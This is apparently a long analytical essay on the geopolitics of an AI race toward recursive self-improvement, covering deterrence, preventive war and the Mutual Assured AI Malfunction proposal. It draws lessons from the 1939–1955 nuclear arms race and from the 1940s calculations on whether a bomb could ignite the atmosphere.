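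That fear may be exaggerated. James Fearon, another political scientist, argues against it in an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Fearon writes that nuclear weapons turned conflicts between major powers from wrestling matches, where size and strength matter most, into auctions, where the side willing to run the greater risk wins. North Korea has about 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. A nuclear power that lost the AI race could likewise resist the winner if it were willing to run the greater risk.

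Fearon expects a nuclear power that has fallen behind to keep its ability to retaliate, even against much better AI. If missile defences became nearly perfect, it could smuggle small warheads into the leading country's cities or hide them on the seabed. If AI could detect submarines anywhere in the oceans, it could move its missile submarines to a large lake. These measures would be dangerous, but they would bring Q closer to −0.5 than to −1 for a nuclear power. The argument doesn't apply to countries without nuclear weapons, and Fearon concedes that it would fail against an AI able to control people's minds. It also offers no protection against political leaders who don't believe it, because the risk they will accept depends on their own estimate of Q.

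### Whether the AI race is brinkmanship

The race to recursive self-improvement (RSI) resembles brinkmanship in that each side's actions endanger both. In Schelling's account of brinkmanship, however, states raise the risk to get something from an opponent, and they have no use for the risk once they succeed. A company that starts RSI wants the more capable AI, and the danger comes from developing it. That danger would exist even if the company had no rivals.

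A risk also has to be visible to put pressure on a rival. In a nuclear crisis, each government wants the other to take the danger seriously. The danger from RSI may be invisible even to the engineers. The company that creates it also has good reason to deny it, because customers, investors and regulators prefer to hear that its AI is safe. A rival that believes these assurances has no reason to back down. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, warns that AGI might emerge gradually and in a way no one can observe. Neither government would then know how close it was to the brink.

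Backing down also achieves less in the AI race. A nuclear crisis ends when one side gives way, but a state that drops out of the AI race still faces the danger from its rival's project. If that project has a probability b of ending in disaster, backing down is worth (1 − b)Q − bL. With the values in the first row of the table and a b of 10 percent, backing down is worth −1.45 instead of −0.5, so the highest total risk the state will accept to stay in the race rises from 14 to 22 percent.

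A race in which nobody uses the danger as leverage is better described as recklessness than as brinkmanship, and the two need different remedies. A state practising brinkmanship knows about the risk and will stop if it gets a concession or meets a more determined opponent. A reckless company may not believe in the risk at all, so it needs evidence that the danger is real, or a rule that forces it to stop.

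Recklessness could still turn into brinkmanship. A government might announce that it will keep accelerating until its rival accepts its terms, hoping the rival is more afraid of an accident. Or it might threaten to attack the rival's data centres. The danger would then be war, which both sides could foresee and either could avoid by giving way.

In Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, disagree about whether a faster race would make such a confrontation more likely. Kreps thinks the greatest danger lies in a long period before AGI, when states may misjudge one another's abilities and intentions, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Brundage argues that speed leads companies to cut corners, and that a state may feel it has to strike first if it thinks its nuclear deterrent is about to become useless. Powell's models support Kreps's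 view that uncertainty is dangerous. But the remedy for uncertainty is openness rather than speed, and governments rushing to win have little reason to be open.

### Why a rising power can't reassure its rivals

In the 1940s some Americans proposed a preventive attack on the Soviet Union, before it grew stronger. War destroys things that both sides value, so there should usually be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), Fearon argued that states sometimes fail to find one partly because of the commitment problem: a state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to use its strength later.

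Suppose countries A and B must divide something worth 1 a year for ten years. If they fight, the winner takes all of it, and the war does each of them damage equivalent to 0.1 a year. B would have a 60 percent chance of winning today, so fighting is worth 0.5 a year to B, or 5 in total. But next year A will have much better AI, and B's chance will fall to 20 percent. From then on B could get only 0.1 a year by fighting, so A has no reason to offer it more. Even if A gives B everything in the first year, B ends up with 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9, which is less than 5, so B attacks now.

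Both countries could have done better. If A gave B 0.55 a year for all ten years, B would get 5.5 instead of 5, and A would get 4.5 instead of the 3 it can expect from a war. But nothing would make A keep doing this once A was strong, and B knows that.

A slow shift in power is much easier to get through without war. Suppose that B's chance of winning falls by 5 percentage points a year. If B waits a year, the amount it could get by fighting falls from 5 to 4.05. A can make up for this loss of 0.95 by giving B nearly everything that year, and the concessions A has to make shrink each year after that. An intelligence explosion would make war more likely even if nobody lost control of the AI, because it could shift the balance of power too quickly for any concession to compensate the side losing power.

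*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies the commitment problem to the United States and adds that even if American leaders sincerely intend to leave other countries alone, a decisive advantage could change their minds, and their successors could have other plans. A government's present behaviour is poor evidence of what it would do with far more power than any government has ever had.

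Private ownership of the AI wouldn't do much to reassure a rival state. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that played the board game Go better than any human. The military researchers treated the company's capabilities as an extension of American state power.

### How likely an attack is

A state with a motive to attack may still decide against it. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may be unsure whether AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, whether the United States is about to get one, and whether the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival. If Beijing gives each of these an even chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, it would put the chance of all three at one in eight.

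Suppose that an attack would certainly stop the American project but had a 5 percent chance of starting a nuclear war, which Beijing considered twice as bad as being dominated. The expected harm from attacking is then 10 percent of the harm of domination, compared with 12.5 percent from waiting, so Beijing would attack. If the attack had only an even chance of working, it would reduce the expected harm from domination by just 6.25 percentage points, too little to justify the risk of war. The United States could also prevent the attack by convincing Beijing that the chance of hostile use was one in ten instead of one in two, which would lower the expected harm from waiting to 2.5 percent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how modest changes in belief can decide whether a state attacks.

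*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a working paper by two RAND researchers, examines three scenarios and judges the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. It finds that a country is relatively more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The commitment problem may explain this, because once one country has AGI, the follower about to catch up is the rising power. The country with the monopoly also knows what AGI can do and may have better weapons to strike with.

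In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) saw a dilemma for policy advisers in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a later version of the study. War becomes more likely if leaders believe in powerful AI, so explaining the technology to them could increase the danger. Keeping leaders uninformed sounds crazy, as Clark says, but the case for informing them is not conclusive.

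China's leaders might also not want to attack. Karl Mueller of RAND suggests in Kreps and colleagues that they could be content to let American companies reach AGI first, expecting China to put it to better use. In that case they would concentrate on espionage, and an attack on American laboratories would destroy the research they hoped to copy.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of preventive attack could prevent a race. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If a state made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. Because every state would expect this, none would make the bid.

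Sabotage could begin with covert cyberattacks and end with missile strikes on data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which calls this kind of regime a "Threat of Sabotage", also lists model poisoning and attacks on the chip supply as methods. It cites three precedents: Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear programme in the Second World War, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. None of those countries could have destroyed American cities in return, and the sabotage did not stop North Korea from acquiring nuclear weapons.

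The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to punish an attack after it has happened. Under MAIM, a state threatens to attack first, so that its rival never gets the advantage it wants. This threat is more credible in one respect, because hacking a data centre isn't suicidal. But the attacker has to recognise a bid for dominance in time, and its sabotage has to work. A nuclear state doesn't have to meet either condition to retaliate against the cities of a country that has just bombed it.

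A bid for dominance is hard to define. If companies hand research over to AI gradually, no single step would justify a missile strike. Schelling described the same weakness in other threats, which an opponent can get around with "salami tactics", taking what it wants in steps too small to fight over. Brundage thinks threats of force are more defensible if they enforce well-defined safety standards that a state has violated, and warns that pre-emptive strikes are more likely without such standards.

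Deterrence also requires the rivals to share certain beliefs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a state will hold back only if it expects others to attack, which it will do only if it thinks they see advanced AI as extremely dangerous or decisive. A government that doesn't believe superintelligence is possible won't expect others to bomb its data centres to prevent it.

Even a clear red line would help little if nobody could tell when a state had crossed it. Brundage doubts that external signs alone will reveal whether computing power is being used for civilian or military work, and a state that fears sabotage has strong reason to hide its most advanced project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a government that wrongly concludes that its rival is training the most advanced AI yet in a particular data centre, and considers firing missiles at the data centre to uphold deterrence.

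An attack on a data centre also leaves the ideas behind the AI intact, and companies may learn to spread training across many sites. If training efficiency continued to double every 4.5 months, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 2,500 two years later. For this reason, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence to slow AI down for a while but not stop it permanently.

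Better security could make MAIM more dangerous. Even in wars involving countries with strong cyber forces, cyberattacks have seldom severely damaged a chosen target. If AI helps companies find and repair their own weaknesses, sabotage will become even harder, and a state that wants to stop its rival may be left with only missiles. Iran has already carried out such strikes, bombing Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in March 2026 during its conflict with the United States. But Iran was already in a conflict, so its decision is a poor guide to whether a government would start one with a nuclear power.

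Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't reject deterrence. An unrestrained race also increases the risk of nuclear war, and they can't determine which of the two dangers is greater. If a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage seemed imminent, sabotage could give safety researchers more time. States in such a standoff might use that time to build AI that seeks power over an opponent, though they would probably want AI to favour their own side in any case. AI that seeks power in this way would be harder to control.

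Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, by the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), among the critiques that give reasons why MAIM may be unstable. Mueller's essay in Kreps and colleagues identifies two general difficulties with deterring attacks on AI. Good defences discourage an attacker only if attacking takes resources, and a state that can launch a cyberattack with almost none may as well try, however small its chance of success. Threats of retaliation are also weak against covert sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to punish. These points suggest that MAIM would probably lead to frequent low-level sabotage, with a constant risk of escalation.

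Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang partially answer all these objections by arguing that MAIM already describes the position of the great powers, since large AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage and no state can make its rivals forget this. Hendrycks and Khoja also defend the idea in a later piece, claiming that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". If that is true, an unreliable threat may still be better than none. Patell and Guest, who quote the claim, object that it overlooks the possibility that a state could deliberately earn its rivals' trust.

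### Restraint, resilience and plans to strike

Patell and Guest consider how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not threaten their survival. A public promise would put its reputation at stake. But a government that secretly wanted to dominate its rivals could make the same promise and break it once it was strong enough. The promise is credible only if the consequences of breaking it would outweigh the benefits of world domination. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving a foreign adversary, and countries that the United States had already overpowered could do little in response.

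Patell and Guest therefore also look for "foreclosure guarantees", measures that would make it very difficult or impossible for the United States to use its advantage in this way. For example, hardware mechanisms could prevent AI systems from having certain capabilities. Some of their other proposals depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. They accept that even these measures would probably not fully reassure a rival that was certain the United States wanted to use a decisive advantage and would soon have one. An unsure rival would need less persuading, and the guarantees would have to last only until the rival caught up. At times during the Cold War, the United States similarly gave up some power by designing its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the ability to win a nuclear war.

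In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr likewise proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller emphasise resilience more. If the American AI industry could lose several data centres without losing much progress, a rival would have less to gain by attacking them. However, a weaker rival's greatest fear is a project that nobody can sabotage. If the United States spread out its computing power without giving any assurances, China might conclude that it had to attack before the project was finished.

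A CNAS report by Jacob Stokes recommends that the US government hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. Stokes wants officials to consider options ranging from diplomacy to military strikes on Chinese data centres. An exercise doesn't commit anyone to an attack, and it might convince officials that the risk of war is too high. But American promises of restraint will be harder to believe if Chinese leaders learn that the United States is also planning for possible strikes on their data centres.

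## What the early nuclear arms race shows

In Premise 5, the early nuclear age serves as a guide to how races for a decisive technology go. Between 1939 and 1955, the United States raced Germany for the atomic bomb, had a monopoly on it for four years, offered to give it up, and then raced the Soviet Union for the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. At each stage, American officials acted on beliefs about a rival that historians can now compare with what the rival was actually doing.

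### The race against Germany

In the winter of 1938–39 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, helped by the exiled physicist Lise Meitner, discovered that uranium nuclei can split. Physicists soon saw that a chain of these splits, or fissions, might power a bomb. Many physicists in Britain and the United States were refugees from Hitler and feared he would get one first. The historian Mark Walker argues in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* that without the German uranium project and credible reports about it, there would have been no atomic bomb in the summer of 1945 and no arms race immediately afterwards.

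This fear led to the Manhattan Project. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) puts the project's cost at $2 billion and its peak workforce at about 125,000. Germany spent an estimated 10 million marks on its wartime nuclear research, about one five-hundredth as much at the 1940 exchange rate.

Germany had in effect dropped out by the middle of 1942. Until then, according to Walker, the two countries' projects had achieved similar results. But the German army had concluded that the research could not affect the outcome of the war, and handed it to a civilian agency. In June 1942, according to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*, Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, told a military delegation that he was sceptical about a bomb. Albert Speer, the armaments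 minister, put the money into the V-2 rocket instead. After the war, hidden British microphones recorded Heisenberg admitting that the scientists would not have had the "moral courage" to ask for 120,000 workers in the spring of 1942.

Historians still argue about how hard the Germans tried. Walker thinks the scientists did as much as they could with the materials they had. Popp and colleagues reply that nobody in the project worked out how a bomb would function, so a German bomb programme "was never started". They also think Germany might have built a few plutonium bombs if it had begun a determined effort by about mid-1940. The fear of a German bomb was therefore reasonable at first, although it turned out to be wrong.

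It also worked in the other direction. Heisenberg kept his funding partly by arguing that the Americans were probably working on the same thing.

American officials believed for years that Germany was well ahead. Popp and colleagues point to evidence that could have made them doubt it. German scientists published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, and the authors included many of the people a bomb project would have needed. Soviet scientists inferred from Heisenberg's book on cosmic rays that Germany was not building a bomb.

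The American Alsos mission, a unit of soldiers and scientists, followed American troops and searched captured laboratories. In November 1944 it reached the University of Strasbourg, where its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found a large collection of papers, according to HistoryNet. Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and would not have one soon.

Work on the bomb went on anyway. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had joined out of fear of Germany, and he left the Los Alamos laboratory on Christmas Eve 1944 because that reason no longer applied. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that in March of that year General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had said over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat asked colleagues who had joined for the same reason he had why they stayed. Most said they were curious whether the calculations were right. Others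 thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, or worried about their careers. Rotblat thought that even these colleagues were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

The first test, Trinity, took place on 16 July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered. The project still had a deadline, but the rival that justified it was now the Soviet Union. Carr (2021), in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*, a history from Los Alamos, explains that officials wanted President Truman to know whether he had a working bomb before he negotiated with Stalin at Potsdam.

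A government can therefore race for years against an opponent that has stopped, and its project may continue after the original threat has ended. The episode is a limited guide to AI, because the United States was still fighting Japan and so had a reason to continue that a peacetime government would lack. Today's rivals are also real, since Chinese companies publish models that anyone can test. But nobody can test a government's intentions this way, and those intentions are what Washington and Beijing are most likely to misjudge.

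### Four years of monopoly

From July 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It had very few of them. The American Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives these totals:

| Year | Weapons | Total explosive power (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
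| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 2,880 |

(A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT. A table by Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, has higher figures, with 235 weapons in 1949.)

Military planners thought they would need about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). By the official count, the United States passed that number in 1951, two years after its nuclear monopoly ended. In the early years it also lacked trained teams to assemble the bombs. Only 23 of the modified B-29 bombers that could carry them were in working order at the end of 1946.

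The shortage was partly a choice. Popp and colleagues calculate that by the end of 1945 the reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, could supply enough plutonium for roughly 36 bombs a year, but the United States built only seven in 1946 and four in 1947. Technical trouble at Hanford explains some of the difference, but a government seeking domination would have treated that trouble as an emergency. Truman did not learn how few bombs he had until 1947. Someone who was present remembered him looking "grim and gray".

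The American nuclear monopoly did not deter Stalin from confronting the West. In June 1948 Soviet forces blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin. The Americans and British supplied the city by air for almost a year, and the United States did not use its atomic bombs.

The early nuclear arms race is the best historical evidence against premise 3. The United States had the atomic bomb, the most powerful weapon built until then, 49 months before the Soviet Union, a much longer lead than today's lead of a few months in AI. It still could not dictate terms to the Soviet Union, because the bomb was only one part of what domination required.

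Someone who accepts premise 3 can reply, as Aschenbrenner does, that AI could build factories, unlike an atomic bomb. In that case, four years might be far more than enough. The American record can't rule that out, though it shows that there can be many separate bottlenecks. It also covers only one country, whose voters wanted their soldiers home. A different government might have used those four years more ruthlessly.

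### Calls to use the monopoly before it ended

Some prominent people did want the United States to exploit its advantage, including the British philosopher Bertrand Russell. In October 1945 he proposed that the United States form a confederation of states, and wrote that war would be justified if the Soviet Union had time to consider and still refused to join. In a private letter of May 1948 he recalled urging the countries that favoured international control of atomic energy to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it let inspectors in.

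Newspapers reported a speech Russell gave that November as a call to attack the Soviet Union at once. In the published text, he described three possibilities if Soviet policy did not change: war before the Soviets had the bomb, a much more destructive war afterwards, or submission. He later denied having supported preventive war, then admitted it in a BBC interview in 1959. He said he had expected the Soviets to give way, but accepted that nobody can threaten war without being prepared to carry out the threat.

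John von Neumann, the mathematician who co-founded game theory, supposedly went further. A 1957 obituary in *Life* magazine reported that he said in 1950 that if you proposed bombing the Soviets tomorrow, he would ask why not today, and if you said five o'clock, he would ask why not one o'clock. The remark is secondhand and was not a worked-out plan. If the date is right, the Soviet Union had already tested its own bomb, so he was not proposing to preserve the American monopoly.

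The US government considered preventive war and rejected it. NSC-68, a secret policy paper of April 1950, said that an atomic attack alone would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender. It also said that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

For four years the United States had what Burdette and Demelash consider the more dangerous motive for attack, the wish to preserve a monopoly, but it did not attack. This is more reassuring if moral objections were the reason, because they might restrain a future leader too. They might not if the United States held back because it had too few bombs, especially if the leader could disable a rival's data centres by cyberattack without killing anyone.

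### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for international control to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. It was based on a report by a group under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who later chaired the American Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch had made it stricter. The main terms were:

- An international authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, from uranium mines to plutonium reactors, and license the harmless ones.
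- Its inspectors would have access to every country.
- Violators would face punishment, and the permanent members of the Security Council could not use their veto to prevent it.
- The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones, but only once the system was working.

A country would have broken the rules merely by opening its own mine or plutonium reactor, so inspectors would not have had to prove what it intended.

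Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. All countries would sign a ban on atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months after it took effect. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain.

Each plan required the other side to take the larger risk first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and given up its own project while the United States still had bombs. If the arrangement had then collapsed, the United States would still have had its bombs and would have known where Soviet targets were. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its main counterweight to the huge Soviet army before anyone could check whether the Soviets were secretly building bombs.

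By 1948 the Soviet Union said it would accept a ban and a control system that began at the same time, but it still would not accept the international ownership and intrusive inspection that most other members considered essential. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that in 1949 the commission's working committee voted 7 to 2, with two abstentions, that further discussion served no useful purpose. Some American scientists blamed their own side as well. In the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1949), a committee from the Brookhaven laboratory criticised the American delegation for offering its plan on a take-it-or-leave-it basis.

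Better sequencing might not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb project in August 1945, and foreign inspectors would have threatened a police state whatever they were looking for. The United States also weakened its case by testing two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, during the talks.

Governments that trusted each other more would still have struggled with the order of steps, because even in a stag hunt neither side can safely disarm first. The superpowers did eventually reach agreements, beginning with a partial test ban in 1963. By then each had a large arsenal, so neither was giving up its protection, and the ban covered only the kinds of test that each could detect from outside the other's territory.

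### The Soviet bomb and the decision on the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. American experts had named 1953 as the earliest probable date, though the United States had earlier overestimated Germany's progress. Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, a study of American atomic intelligence, blames the underestimate on the government, which had dismantled much of its wartime intelligence organisation. Several agencies then collected scraps of information, and analysts filled the gaps with guesses based on how long the Americans and Germans had taken.

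Spies had helped the Soviets, including four at Los Alamos by Carr's count. The most important, the German-born physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet project a year or two. Even without the spies, then, the Soviets would probably have had a bomb sooner than the Americans forecast.

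The loss of the monopoly revived a proposal for a much more powerful weapon. A hydrogen bomb, or "Super", uses a fission bomb to start fusion in hydrogen, and designers can make it almost as powerful as they like. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee (1949), a group of scientists and engineers under Robert Oppenheimer, considered whether to develop it in a crash programme. The committee thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of succeeding within five years, but all eight members present opposed the crash programme.

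They disagreed about what to do instead. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, thought the United States should never build a weapon whose main use would be to kill civilians on a vast scale, and hoped its refusal would set an example that limited war. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon evil "in any light", but wanted the United States to give it up as part of an international pledge. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because the United States would probably detect another country's test and could use its growing stock of atomic bombs to retaliate against any use of the new weapon.

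Truman overruled the advisers who opposed developing the hydrogen bomb. In the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), dated 31 January, he said he had directed the Atomic Energy Commission to continue work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. In a narrower letter that day to the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, he told the commission to find out whether the weapon was technically feasible, and left the scale and pace of the work to the commission and the Defense Department. But a president can't easily cancel such a project after announcing it publicly.

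The United States exploded its first hydrogen device on 1 November 1952. It weighed more than 80 tons, so no aircraft could have dropped it. In August 1953, the Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb that got part of its power from fusion. The Soviets tested their first full hydrogen bomb on 22 November 1955, according to JFK+50's *TRUMAN AUTHORIZES H-BOMB* (2020). The American lead was nine months or three years, depending on which Soviet test one counts.

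Fuchs gets too much of the credit for the Soviet success. History.com's *This Day In History* claims that his spying gave the Soviets everything the Americans knew about building a hydrogen bomb. But he left Los Alamos in 1946, the design he knew about didn't work, and the Americans didn't find a working one until 1951.

Whether restraint would have been safe is still disputed. If the United States had waited until the Soviet test of August 1953, it would have had about a thousand atomic bombs to deter an attack. The largest of these was about as powerful as the Soviet weapon. Waiting would have made the country only slightly less secure, as Fermi and Rabi had argued. But it might not have stopped the Soviets, who had begun work on a hydrogen bomb before Truman's announcement. Andrei Sakharov, one of the Soviet bomb's chief designers, later wrote that Stalin's government would have taken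 American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness.

The case for waiting therefore depended on the ability to detect a rival's progress and respond in time, not on Soviet goodwill. Truman's advisers had just learned that their forecasts of Soviet progress were unreliable. Between 1950 and 1955, the number of American nuclear weapons grew about eightfold and their total explosive power about 300-fold.

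### How the two races compare

The features that shaped the nuclear race are present in the race to RSI to very different degrees:

| | Nuclear weapons, 1939–55 | RSI |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tests | Fallout gave away the Soviet test within days | A company can train and use a model without outsiders knowing |
| Scarce material | Enriched uranium and plutonium, from huge special plants | Advanced chips, which are also in wide ordinary use |
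| Control | Governments owned the bombs and directed the work | Private companies own the leading models |
| Profit | None from the bomb itself | Large, and dependent on having a competitive model |
| Copying | A stolen design still required years of plutonium production | A stolen model runs as soon as the thief has enough chips |
| Improvement | A few large steps, with little military need for more beyond some point | Continuous, with no obvious stopping point |
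| Can the loser deter the winner later? | Yes, with a modest number of bombs | Unknown |

RSI is harder to restrain than the hydrogen bomb was because it is easier to hide and more profitable. Fermi and Rabi could propose a pledge without inspectors because a bomb test is hard to hide. No comparable signal would show that a company had handed its research over to AI. A government that gave up the hydrogen bomb would have saved money, but a company that gives up RSI may lose its customers to a competitor that doesn't.

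In *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, the historian Garton Ash (2026) emphasises the commercial competition to develop AI. By contrast, a few states tightly controlled the development of nuclear weapons. Garton Ash doubts that even a disaster on the scale of Hiroshima would unite people to control AI. The events of the 1940s support his pessimism, since the Baruch Plan was proposed within a year of Hiroshima and failed.

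The contrast between state and private control is weakening, however. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026), Gordon Goldstein cites reports that Anthropic had placed engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreigners' access to its two newest models. Goldstein defends the nuclear comparison on practical grounds. He describes a coordinated slowdown of RSI as arms control and thinks it would be harder to achieve than Anthropic has suggested.

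Chips are the closest equivalent to uranium in the AI race. Oak Ridge, the main American enrichment site, used almost 1 percent of the country's electricity by the end of the war, and the largest AI data centres are similarly hard to conceal. But a plant for bomb-grade uranium had one main purpose, and Baruch's authority could have banned countries from owning one. Inspectors would have to determine whether a data centre was training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions.

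Easy copying, which makes a lasting monopoly less likely, also means that a dangerous system could spread much faster than the bomb did.

*Why the nuclear analogy is wrong for artificial intelligence* (Moratto, 2026) rejects the comparison altogether. Moratto argues that AI won't settle into a stable balance of power, and that a plateau can come only from control "of the continuum". Continuous improvement is a serious objection to using the Cold War as a model. Once a country could destroy its enemy's cities, a better bomb gave it little extra protection, so a follower could have enough weapons without catching up. If there is no level of AI capability that is enough in this sense, a follower might never be safe, and an agreement that froze both sides at today's level would need constant revision.

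However, the objection assumes that a follower needs its own advanced AI to counter the leader's. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still deter the winner, nuclear-armed losers already have the weapons that the Soviet Union spent four years building, and the RSI race could end in the same kind of standoff. But if AI could find and disable those warheads, the Soviet recovery after 1945 would not be a useful precedent, because a follower would have no time to repeat it.

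## Whether the first bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, three years before the first atomic bomb was tested, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the explosion might start a fusion reaction in the air that would spread around the Earth.

The physicists who studied the question concluded well before the test that a bomb could not ignite the air. Their evidence was good, though thinner than it later became. In the popular version of the story, the scientists instead found a small chance that they would destroy the world and ran the test anyway. Zhao's comparison with AI relies on something close to this version.

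### Teller's question

In 1942 Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theorists at Berkeley to think about how a bomb would work. One of them was Hans Bethe, an authority on the fusion reactions that power the stars, who later ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos. The group was discussing whether the heat of a fission bomb could ignite a tank of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, when Teller asked whether the same heat could make the nitrogen in the air fuse. Bethe described this exchange in 1991 to the science journalist John Horgan, who published the interview in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

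Oppenheimer was alarmed and went to tell Arthur Compton, the Nobel Prize-winning physicist who directed the project's Chicago laboratory. Compton was on holiday in Michigan, so Oppenheimer took a train across the country to see him. According to Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, the two men talked beside Otsego Lake and decided that only further experiments could confirm that the air was safe. (Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates the visit to July 1943, but Bethe's account and Compton's memoir both put it in 1942.)

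Bethe, meanwhile, calculated how likely two nitrogen nuclei were to get close enough to react, and found it "incredibly unlikely". He recalled that this quickly convinced Teller, and Oppenheimer too when he returned from Michigan. In a 1982 interview that Nautilus quotes, Bethe said he had not believed in the danger "from the first minute" and had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation. Bethe was recalling these events 40 to 50 years later, and his account reflects well on him, but no other participant is known to have contradicted him about how the discussion ended.

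### Why the air doesn't burn

The fullest surviving calculation is *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, usually known by its number, LA-602. A nuclear reaction would spread through the air only if the burning region produced heat faster than it lost it, so they compared the two rates at every temperature they thought worth considering.

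The heat would come from the fusion of nitrogen nuclei. Two nitrogen nuclei repel each other because both are positively charged. To touch, they have to collide with an energy of roughly 8.6 million electron volts (MeV), although quantum mechanics gives slower nuclei a small chance of fusing too. Of the likely reactions, the one that releases the most energy produces a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus, which fly apart with 17.7 MeV between them and heat other nuclei by hitting them. Nitrogen was a greater concern than oxygen, the other main gas in air, because oxygen nuclei are more stable and would release less energy.

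The average energy that fusion produces per nitrogen nucleus per second is

½ × N × σ × v × Q

- N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air, about 4 × 10^19.
- σ is the target area that one nucleus presents to another. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller used 2 × 10^−24 square centimetres, which is roughly the full width of the nuclei.
- v is the average speed at which the nuclei approach each other.
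- Q is the energy from each reaction, 17.7 MeV.

The half is there because each reaction uses up two nuclei. Physicists often give very high temperatures in MeV, where 1 MeV is about 11.6 billion degrees. At a temperature of 10 MeV, v is about 1.9 × 10^9 centimetres per second, or 6 percent of the speed of light. The formula then gives 1.3 million MeV per second. If none of that energy escaped, the nuclei would double their energy in about 11 microseconds.

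But energy does escape, mainly through the electrons, which have separated from their atoms at these temperatures. The nuclei collide with the electrons and give them energy. When an electron swerves past a nucleus, it emits X-rays, a process called bremsstrahlung (German for "braking radiation"). Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they leave the hot region without warming it.

LA-602 calls the ratio of energy lost to energy gained the "safety factor". If it is above 1, the air cools and the reaction dies. LA-602 found that it was above 1 at every temperature. The ratio falls as the air gets hotter, because more of the nuclei can overcome their repulsion, and it reaches its lowest value, about 1.6, at just over 10 MeV. *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), the laboratory's official history, gives a ratio of 60 at 3 MeV.

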